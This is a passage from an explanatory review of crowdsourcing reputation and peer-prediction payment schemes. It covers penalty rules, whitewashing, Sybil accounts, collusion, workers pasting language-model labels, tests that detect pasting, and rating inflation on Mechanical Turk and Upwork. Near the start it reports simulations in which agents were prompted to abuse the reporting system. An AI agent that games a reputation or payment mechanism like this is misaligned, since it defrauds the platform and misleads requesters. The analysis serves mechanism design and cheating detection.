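| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and beat RepVote in 10. Backfire came first more often than EscRepVote, mainly when the prompts told agents to abuse the system, but it did worse than chance against one of the other groups. EscRepVote is the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know which kind of cheaters it has.

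The margins between RepVote and EscRepVote are less certain. In the marketing environment with specially trained agents, EscRepVote with k = 3 scored 2.76 over eight seeds, but 3.40 when Ye and Steinhardt reran that setting with four seeds to compare values of k. That difference of 0.64 is larger than the 0.46 between EscRepVote's 2.76 and RepVote's 2.30. Fifteen rounds are also too few to test laundering, which takes hundreds of reports to benefit the reporter.

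### The price of escalating penalties

Fifteen rounds are also too few to show how EscRepVote affects honest reporters. Under this rule, the standing of anyone who errs at a steady rate tends to zero. An honest reporter who errs 5% of the time has 10 false reports after 200. EscRepVote counts these as 165, which gives a standing of 0.54. After 1,000 reports the standing is 0.20, lower than that of a newcomer who has just filed two false reports under RepVote.

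For an error rate e and k = 3, the standing falls below the starting value of 2/3 after about

(1 − 4e) / (3e²)

reports. That is about 3,200 reports for someone who errs 1% of the time, 107 at 5% and only 20 at 10%. Mistakes by the verifier count as errors too. If a crowdsourcing platform treated every mismatch with a peer as a false report, honest reporters in the photograph example, who mismatch 24% of the time, would drop below the starting value almost at once.

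The platform could limit the damage by counting only the last 100 reports. An honest reporter with five errors among them has a standing of 0.68, and a launderer with 33 lies has 0.04. But no rule that only counts rejected reports can catch a launderer who lies as rarely as honest people err. Such a launderer can file five false reports in every 100 and choose the five that do the most harm. To catch this launderer, the platform has to look at what the rejected reports have in common, for example whether they all harm the same rival.

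### Starting again under a new name

Whitewashing means dropping a bad standing by returning under a new identity. It undoes any penalty that leaves a reporter worse off than a newcomer. Under EscRepVote, it would appeal even to honest veterans, because someone with a standing of 0.20 after 1,000 mostly correct reports could get back to 0.67 by registering again. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations couldn't show this because no agent could join or return.

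The usual defense against people who return under new names is to make newcomers start at the bottom, as the reputation system Sporas does. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's analysis of cheap pseudonyms, which Prost summarizes, found that if anyone can get a new name for free, the community has to distrust every newcomer. This is inefficient because most of them may be honest. In the exclusion protocol, for example, a worker who faces five rounds without tasks can avoid them by registering again, unless new workers also have to wait five rounds. With a price of 1 and an effort cost of 0.4, each honest newcomer loses 3.0 in income, net of effort, during the wait.

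PropeRBoost also lets spammers gain by opening new accounts. A spammer who opens one for every bundle always earns ρ₀/(1 + ρ₀) of full pay, or 9% when the starting standing ρ₀ is 0.1. Over 500 bundles, that comes to full pay for about 45, compared with at most 6 for a spammer who keeps one account. Cutting ρ₀ to 0.01 lowers the spammer's share to 1%, or 5 bundles in all, but roughly doubles the time an honest newcomer takes to reach half pay.

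A platform could avoid some of this cost by holding back early earnings. Suppose ρ₀ is 0.1 and the platform withholds each account's first 6 bundles' worth of pay until ρ reaches 1. New accounts are then worth almost nothing to a spammer. An honest newcomer is eventually paid in full, but has to complete about 41 bundles before the first payment, which few people could afford unless the bundles are short.

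Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person one free pseudonym that can't be replaced. Newcomers could then start with normal trust, since a bad record would stay with its owner. The difficulty is that an authority has to check that nobody gets a second pseudonym, although cryptography can keep the authority from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom.

### Accounts that vouch for each other

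The same weakness lets one person run many accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The accounts can earn money by agreeing with each other, even under RPTSC.

Suppose someone has several accounts on the photograph platform. For each photograph, they pick "acceptable" (A) with probability 80% or "objectionable" (B) with probability 20%, and submit that answer from every account without looking at the photograph. When RPTSC pairs two of these accounts, their answers always match, which pays 0.25α on A and 4α on B, or α on average. When it pairs one of them with an honest reporter, the average payment is zero. If two of a photograph's five reporters are this person's accounts, each is paired with the other a quarter of the time and earns 0.25α on average, the same as an honest reporter who does the work. With three accounts out of five, each earns 0.5α.

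Random assignment spreads the accounts over many photographs, and each then earns roughly α times the owner's share of all accounts. Honest work earns 0.25α before effort, so matching that would take about a quarter of the platform's accounts, which few people control. But if α is five times the effort cost, honest work nets only 0.05α after effort, and an owner with about 4% of the accounts does as well without looking at the photographs. Raising α makes the attack less attractive compared with honest work, though it also raises what the accounts collect.

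Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found signs of something like this in a short paid survey about drones. On Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of 49 participants had closely related internet addresses, while none did on Prolific, a platform for academic research. All the participants had approval rates above 98%. Related addresses aren't proof, because people may share a provider or a service that hides addresses. Still, a platform can easily refuse to pair such accounts.

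John Douceur showed that without a central authority that vouches for identities, a network can't prevent Sybil attacks under realistic assumptions. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that if a formula bases reputations on other accounts' endorsements and treats all accounts alike, somebody can always gain by creating fake accounts. For example, an attacker can copy the whole network of endorsements with fake accounts, and the copy of the best-rated account is then rated as highly as the original. Some formulas that measure trust from a particular starting point resist the attack, because endorsements among accounts with no connection to that point carry no weight.

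Prost's publishing network, MagMell, scores each account on several signals and ranks it by the lowest. An account with signals of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 gets 0.3. If friends raise its first signal to 1, its score stays at 0.3, while an average would rise from 0.60 to 0.67. In simulations on synthetic data, networks of fake identities and rings of colluding authors lost rank once they cheated more than a little. But honest accounts' ranks also matched the quality of their work less well, since one weak signal lowers the rank of an otherwise excellent scientist.

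### Everyone gives the same answer

Separate people can also collude, most simply by all giving the same answer to every task. The proof by Kanaparthy and colleagues that TERM resists this strategy shows only that colluders score the same as honest reporters. It also understates honest reporters' scores, because it sets their chance of matching a peer equal to the base rate of their answer, which is true only of someone who never looked at the task. Honest reporters would outscore colluders if both took equally long, but colluders can answer much faster because they don't need to look. Once everyone else colludes, a lone honest reporter who gives a different answer never matches and scores zero.

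RPTSC also pays such colluders nothing on average when only some reporters collude. Suppose half of the reporters always say A, which raises the base rate of A to 0.9. A colluder's chance of a match is also 0.9, so colluders earn zero on average. An honest reporter still averages 0.22α, compared with 0.25α in an honest crowd. A platform that can't collect fines loses part of this advantage. If it adds α to every payment so that none is negative, colluders average α without doing any work.

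### Strangers who ask the same language model

RPTSC cancels the reward for giving the same answer for every photograph, but it still rewards reporters whose answers match on each photograph. Someone with several accounts gets these matches by picking a random answer for each photograph and submitting it from every account. Reporters who paste answers from the same language model also match, even if they don't know each other.

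When two reporters use the same method, RPTSC's average payment is α times the sum of their match probabilities for each answer, minus α. For honest reporters this is (0.85 + 0.40 − 1)α = 0.25α. If reporters instead ask a model that labels 20% of the photographs objectionable, and two people who ask it separately get the same label 97% of the time, they match with probability 0.98 on A and 0.925 on B. They earn about 0.91α, more than three times as much as honest reporters.

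In a mixed crowd, reporters who paste a model's labels are paired with each other less often. Even if the model's labels were unrelated to what people see, pasting would pay better than looking once about 22% of reporters did it, without counting the effort saved. Real models agree with people to some extent, which lowers the threshold. The pasters' standings would rise along with their pay, and platforms that give high-standing reporters more influence would give the model's opinions more weight with every round.

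This matters most where the platform wants human judgment, such as which of two texts people prefer or whether a comment is offensive. A requester who is happy with the model's labels can buy them directly for much less.

### How common is it?

Estimates of language model use vary widely by platform. In Xu and Malkin's surveys from the summer of 2025, 8% of participants on Prolific probably used a language model for their written answers, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The researchers counted anyone who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer into every open question, or admitted to using AI. They could not confirm individual cases.

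The suspected users' answers were also more alike than the other participants' answers, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.54 compared with 0.35. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, but only one of the other 153 participants did. Paying participants for agreement would have rewarded the suspected users.

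The most direct evidence gives a much lower figure, 1% of submissions. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked workers on Prolific for their ChatGPT histories and matched these with their submissions. The 408 participants used ChatGPT at least weekly and had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The share made with ChatGPT's help hadn't risen detectably over that period. About 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

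The true share could be higher, since about three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues didn't collect those histories. It could be lower across Prolific as a whole, where many people don't use ChatGPT every week. Pasting could be common on some tasks even if the average is low. Peer-prediction payments could also make pasting more common by rewarding it.

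Researchers who run such studies notice the problem more often than one would expect from the 1%. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had seen workers use language models. Nearly a third of those 44 gave high similarity between workers as one of the signs. These researchers therefore see a sign of cheating in the agreement that peer prediction rewards as evidence of honest work.

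### Tests against pasted answers

The simplest measures are meant to make pasting harder. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 workers on Mechanical Turk. Suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were now useless, such as "yes" in answer to an open question. Another 13.7% had no typing data, probably because the workers had switched off the code that recorded it. On Prolific, none of the 50 participants asked not to use AI seemed to use it, compared with 4 of 50 who weren't asked. That difference could be due to chance.

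Other checks are meant to detect programs that complete whole studies without a person. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test by Can Çelebi, Christine Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific participants but only 17% of AI agents passed a video-based check. The check doesn't stop a person who watches the video and then pastes the answers.

Multiple-choice answers leave no writing style to examine. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or other short answers, which Prolific's detector for AI text doesn't cover. For such tasks, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a peer-prediction score that removes whatever a language model could have supplied. For tasks with two answers, it works as follows:

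1. The requester asks a language model to label the tasks, or a share of them, and sorts them into piles by the model's label.
2. A reporter gains a point if their answer to a task matches a peer's answer to the same task.
3. The reporter loses a point if that answer also matches the peer's answer to a different task from the same pile.
4. The requester averages the results over many tasks.

If the model always gives a photograph the same label, reporters who paste its answer say B for every photograph in the "objectionable" pile. They agree as often on different photographs as on the same one, so they score zero. Honest reporters notice things the model misses, so they agree more often on the same photograph than on two different ones from the pile, and they score above zero.

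A model's answers vary from run to run, and the score protects against every kind of cheating only if the requester's labels explain nearly all the agreement between workers who paste in model answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this condition with five models on sets of human judgments, and it did not hold. Even two runs of the same model agreed more than a third run could explain.

A weaker condition did hold when the requester used the same model as the workers who pasted its answers. After the sorting, workers who answered for themselves agreed with each other more than pasters agreed with them or with each other. This is enough against workers who do some tasks honestly and paste or guess the rest, but not against workers who look at every task and blend their own view with the model's. The requester also has to guess which model the workers use.

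To test how well the scores detect cheating, the researchers replaced some of the workers in real data with simulated cheats, who pasted from GPT-4, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows the probability that an honest worker scored higher than a cheat, where 0.5 is chance. In nine trials out of ten, this probability was at least as high as the figure in the "weak trial" column.

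| Score | Toxic comments, average | Toxic comments, weak trial | Preferences between AI answers, average | Preferences, weak trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain output agreement | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Agreement minus agreement on other tasks | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Joint estimate of answers and reliability | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Agreement within piles | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

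The new score gained little on toxic comments but a lot on preferences, where, before the sorting, two experts agreed with each other less than GPT-4 agreed with people. Labeling half of the tasks with the model was usually enough to beat the same score without sorting, so the test is cheap to run. But all five models are now old. As newer models reproduce human judgments more closely, less human agreement remains after the sorting, and the gap between honest workers and those who paste model answers shrinks.

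A few workers do most of the pasting, so carrying the score from study to study should help, and Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers across studies for this reason. But their figures imply that even the heaviest users pasted in only about 5 or 6% of their submissions, so a standing averaged over all their work would hardly drop. It would drop more if the platform gave more weight to the tasks where pasting is most tempting, such as long written answers, or kept a separate standing for each kind of task.

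## What happened when platforms scored real workers?

Most platforms that score real workers use a much simpler method than TERM or PropeRBoost. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, each worker has an approval rating, the share of their submitted tasks that requesters accepted, and requesters can exclude anyone below a chosen level. The rating involves no comparison with peers, but researchers have used it to choose participants for more than a decade, so it is still useful evidence on whether a worker's reputation score predicts careful work.

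### Does a high approval rating still predict careful work?

The usual justification for the filter is a 2014 study by Eyal Peer, Joachim Vosgerau and Alessandro Acquisti. They found that workers with a high reputation gave more consistent answers and failed fewer attention checks, which are questions that only test whether someone is reading. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026), a market experiment, still cites this finding as a reason to admit only workers with more than 95% approval and over 500 approved tasks.

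*Data quality in online human-subjects research* cites evidence that incoherent and inconsistent answers on Mechanical Turk have become more common since 2015. In 2018, researchers noticed so many poor answers that they spoke of a "bot crisis". *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* describes how the company CloudResearch responded by vetting workers itself and offering researchers an approved group.

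More recent research also supports relying on vetting more than on the rating. In *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, Shimoni and Axelrod (2025) tested more than 1,300 workers in three groups. One had no entry requirement, one required an approval rating of at least 95%, and one consisted of "master" workers, whom Amazon selects for strong performance. The masters almost never missed an attention check, answered reliably and showed no tendency to tick the same option for every question. Shimoni and Axelrod recommend using masters, especially for studies that don't need newcomers.

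*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) describes a video quality rating test that researchers ran five times on each of two platforms, with new participants every time. On Mechanical Turk they used workers they had already vetted. On Prolific they required only at least 98% approval and 500 submissions. Both platforms gave similarly reproducible results, and their scores correlated at 0.96 when averaged over all videos with the same kind of distortion. An approval rating and some experience were therefore enough on Prolific, but the researchers did not test a lower-rated group, so they could not show that the filter made the difference.

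The same approval-rate filter can admit very different people on different platforms. Everyone in Xu and Malkin's surveys had an approval rate over 98%, yet suspected language-model use was about ten times as common on Mechanical Turk as on Prolific. Only 67% of the suspected users answered an easy comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the other participants, although every language model the researchers tried got it right. Perhaps these participants pasted in a model's long answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

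The suspected workers' approval ratings probably didn't suffer, because Xu and Malkin paid everyone. An approval rating falls only when a requester notices bad work and rejects it. If requesters reject 4% of careless work, a worker who is always careless ends up with 96% approval and passes a filter set at 95%.

### Why nearly everyone has a top score

Raters avoid giving bad marks, even to people they hope never to work with again, so nearly everyone ends up with a top score. In 2015, John Horton and Joseph Golden used data from an online labor market to describe this problem, which they called reputation inflation. They later developed the work with Apostolos Filippas.

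*Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2019) reports that approval rates on Mechanical Turk are often above 97%, whatever the quality of the work. The paper's explanation is that a requester who rejects work has to deal with the complaints and may feel bad about damaging someone's income, while the benefit of an honest mark goes to other requesters, who will know whom to avoid.

The same pattern appears in the Upwork records that Xie and colleagues collected, which cover 150,297 programming jobs from 2000 to 2015. Clients rated the jobs from one to five stars. About 91% of the ratings were five stars, and 99.76% of the jobs went to freelancers whose most common rating was five stars. Some of this probably reflects good work, since clients choose whom to hire and weak freelancers tend to leave. But the stars give clients little help in comparing two freelancers.

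Score inflation would disable most rules that use a standing. REFORM gives a second pairing only to a reporter who outranks the first peer. If 90% of reporters share the top score, each of them outranks at most 10% of their peers. In the photograph example, an honest reporter who saw something objectionable would then lose money 58% of the time, compared with 60% without second pairings. A pay scale based on inflated scores would pay careless workers almost as much as careful ones.

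Requesters' mistakes also weaken exclusion as a deterrent. If requesters reject 1% of good work and only 10% of careless work, a task pays 1 and the effort costs 0.4, then a five-round exclusion can't deter slacking, however patient the worker is. A permanent ban works only if the worker's discount factor δ is at least 0.89, compared with 0.40 when requesters make no mistakes.

A reputation score based on agreement between workers' reports avoids the social pressure against giving bad marks, because a mismatch lowers the score automatically. Scores can still bunch together if the formula has a ceiling, as TERM's does, but a platform can fix that by changing the formula.

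### Boomerang: raters who live with their ratings

Gaikwad and colleagues tried to give raters a selfish reason to be honest. Their system, Boomerang, runs on the experimental crowdsourcing platform Daemo and has raters choose between "below," "meets" and "exceeds" expectations.

When a requester posts a new task, Boomerang first opens it only to workers whom that requester gave the top rating. It then tracks how fast they complete the work. If they start at 100 tasks an hour, for example, Boomerang might open the task to the next group when they slow to 30. A requester who overrates a poor worker therefore gets that worker back on the next job. Workers also rate requesters, and each worker's ratings determine which requesters' tasks appear at the top of that worker's list.

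Boomerang also shows workers how often each requester rejects work from people with ratings like theirs. Requesters who accept everything should attract careless workers, and requesters who reject too much should drive good workers away.

Gaikwad and colleagues ran four small experiments. In the first, requesters rated the results of three difficult tasks, such as summarizing a video. They then made ten private choices, each time picking the best of three workers, and the researchers counted how many of these choices the ratings predicted. Guessing would predict 3.3 of the ten on average. In the second, Mechanical Turk workers did 14 tasks for seven requesters, rated the requesters and made the same kind of private choices. In the third, requesters accepted or rejected work that the researchers had already labeled as correct or incorrect. The effect size d is the difference between the two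 groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group, and values above 0.8 usually count as large.

| Participants | Measure | Ordinary system | Boomerang | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 requesters | Private choices predicted by ratings, out of 10 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| 42 workers | Private choices predicted by ratings, out of 10 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.80 or 0.89 (the paper prints both) |
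| 12 requesters | Correct decisions to accept or reject | 66% | 78% | 1.29 |

Requesters' ratings went from 0.6 correct predictions above chance to 1.3, which made them about twice as informative but still not very informative. Their rating inflation fell a lot, from an average of 15.2 top marks out of 21 under the ordinary system to 8.7 under Boomerang. Workers changed less, from 3.5 top marks out of seven to 3.0.

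The fourth experiment tested whether workers care about rejection rates. The researchers assigned the rates to requesters at random and gave 40 workers fifteen minutes to earn as much as they could. Of the 180 tasks they completed, 75% came from requesters with rejection rates of 3% or less. Workers were no more likely to avoid requesters who rejected about half of all work than those who rejected 10 to 20%.

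These results are encouraging, but the consequences were partly artificial. In the first experiment, the researchers simulated them by making highly rated workers twice as likely to appear in the next task. Requesters therefore saw more work from the people they had rated highly, which may have made their later choices match their ratings better. In the second, workers expected a further round of tasks that never took place.

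Gaikwad and colleagues think that their experiments understate the effect, because real users would have a longer-term stake in good matches. That is plausible, but real users would also face more pressure to rate generously, since workers can complain about low ratings. A requester who posts a single job has no stake in future matches. The idea also does not carry over easily to people who label photographs, because a careless label never affects the person who gave it.

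### Crowd Guilds: workers who rate one another

Many of the same researchers also tried moving the judging from requesters to workers. *Crowd Guilds* (Whiting, Gamage and colleagues, 2016) borrowed the idea from medieval guilds, which certified the skill of their own members. On Daemo, every worker starts at level 1. The platform picks about one in ten of a worker's tasks at random and pays someone one level higher to review it. Neither knows who the other is. The reviewer judges whether the work suits a lower level, the same level, or one or two levels up. A moving average of the last ten reviews decides promotions and demotions, and the platform recommends higher wages for higher levels. Workers also review the reviews, so that senior members can't easily abuse their position.

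Whiting and colleagues recruited 300 workers from Mechanical Turk and assigned them at random to a guild or a control group for two weeks. Workers in the control group also reviewed one another's work, but the reviews had no consequences and the workers being reviewed never saw them. The researchers measured each worker's true accuracy using tasks with known answers.

Reviewers in the guild were stricter, giving an average mark of 2.5 out of 4 compared with 3.0 in the control group, a difference much too large to be chance. Peer marks also correlated more strongly with true accuracy in the guild (0.36) than in the control group (0.18), but this gap could be chance. The reported figures imply roughly 100 workers in one group and 90 in the other, and with so few, a gap this large would appear almost one time in five if the true correlations were equal. Whiting and colleagues conclude that the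 guild's marks were more accurate because only the guild's correlation is statistically significant, which doesn't test the difference between the two.

The better-supported finding is that Mechanical Turk's own approval rating did not predict a worker's accuracy in a joint analysis of both groups. The number of accepted tasks did not predict it either, but the average peer mark did. Even so, all the measures together explained only about 4% of the differences in accuracy.

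Some workers disliked the system. One complained that reviewers were harsh in order to prove they deserved their own level, and a few wanted to work alone without depending on others' opinions. Reviewers do have a conflict of interest, because if requesters pay more for level 2, workers at that level have a reason to keep others out. Hiding names prevents favors between friends but doesn't remove this incentive, and Whiting and colleagues worry that the levels could become an oligarchy.

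A dishonest rating in Boomerang directly hurts the person who gave it, while a dishonest reviewer in a guild risks only having the review rated poorly. Guilds, however, can judge workers who never meet the same requester twice.

### The Upwork calculation

Xie and colleagues designed a reputation scheme that temporarily blocks workers after a set number of errors. They calculated that the scheme, with settings chosen for Upwork, achieves 98.82% of the maximum efficiency while giving up 4% of the platform's revenue. No freelancers worked under the scheme, and the calculation used some quantities from Upwork's records and assumed values for the rest.

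| Quantity | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Ratings and prices | Records of 150,297 jobs by 9,592 freelancers |
| A freelancer's skill | Their most common star rating |
| The cost of full effort | The price they ask |
| Bad marks for the best work | The share of ratings below five stars among usually five-star freelancers (8.9%), assuming they always made a full effort |
| Patience | Set at δ = 0.999 |
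| How freelancers react to being blocked | Derived from the theory |

Efficiency here means how many jobs a given budget can pay for. In the model, two freelancers do each job and the better one gets the reward, so the reward must be at least twice the cost of effort. Xie and colleagues calculate that blocking people for 6 rounds after 13 errors requires a reward of 2.024 times the cost, so efficiency is 2/2.024, or 98.8%. The revenue loss comes from the time that good freelancers spend blocked because of undeserved bad marks.

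The reward can be this low because the model assumes that 99.76% of jobs go to fully skilled freelancers, a figure taken from the inflated star ratings. If the true share were 95%, the same formula with the same settings would require a reward of 2.7 times the cost, and efficiency would fall to 74%. At a share of 90%, efficiency would fall to 45%. The platform could raise this to about 87% by blocking people for 30 rounds, but then about 16% of good freelancers would be blocked at any time.

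Xie and Lui, in *Incentive Mechanism and Rating System Design for Crowdsourcing Systems*, made a similar calculation with data from the freelancing site Elance. They group several jobs together and give the whole reward to the highest-rated freelancer, or split it if there is a tie. Their model reaches at least 99.95% of maximum efficiency, with a wait of up to 2.4 hours to form a group, but this figure again depends on how the model's freelancers behave. They also conclude that Elance could simplify its rating scale to two ratings, which is probably sound advice where most clients choose five stars.

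### Work concentrates on the top-rated

Ratings can also change who gets the work. In the market experiment in *How to Disrupt a Market*, one extra point in a seller's average rating multiplied the odds that a buyer would choose that seller by about 2.2 in the basic version and by between 2.5 and 4.1 in three variants. Part of this increase may come from buyers' own experience with the sellers, since good sellers also earn good ratings.

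When all requesters reason this way, a few workers get more jobs than they can handle while others sit idle. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2016) call this herding in *Mitigating Herding in Hierarchical Crowdsourcing Networks* and warn that it can make a whole system break down. They propose a software assistant that advises workers when to accept a job, what to charge and when to pass work on to someone they trust.

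The proposed remedy did better than four existing methods in simulations on a network of who trusts whom from Epinions, a consumer review site. But the simulated workers' behavior came from formulas, and one of them looks wrong because, as printed, demand for a worker rises with their price and falls as their reputation score improves. The study therefore supports the remedy only weakly, and it doesn't measure how concentrated work is among real workers.

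The Upwork figures don't settle that question either. Freelancers who usually received five stars got 99.76% of jobs, but this would show concentration only if few freelancers had that rating, which is unlikely given rating inflation.

Boomerang could make concentration worse. A newcomer starts at 1.99, just below the 2 given for a middle mark, so they wait behind everyone with an average or better record. If the favorites work fast enough, they finish the task before it reaches anyone else. The newcomer then can't earn a better mark, and the requester never finds out whether the newcomer is good.

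### The experiment that seems to be missing

None of these studies, or those described earlier, tied people's pay or pairing to a standing built from agreement with peers. REFORM and PropeRBoost have been tested only on simulated reporters. The EPFL students who graded one another's quizzes earned bonus points for agreement, but no standing carried over from one quiz to the next. An experiment with this kind of standing may exist, but the designers of these schemes would probably know of it.

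Crowd Guilds comes closest, since a worker's standing depends on peers and affects recommended wages. But the peers judged the quality of the work instead of answering the same task independently, so workers gained nothing by guessing what others would say. The experiment also didn't test whether higher wages made anyone work harder.

One obstacle to testing PropeRBoost on real workers is the time it would take. Guild members completed an average of 87 tasks each in two weeks. With the settings from PropeRBoost's main simulation, a good worker needs over 1,100 tasks to reach half pay, and 87 tasks would raise the pay scale only from 9% to about 11%. A two-week experiment could show how people react to very low starting pay, but not whether the prospect of a good standing keeps them honest.
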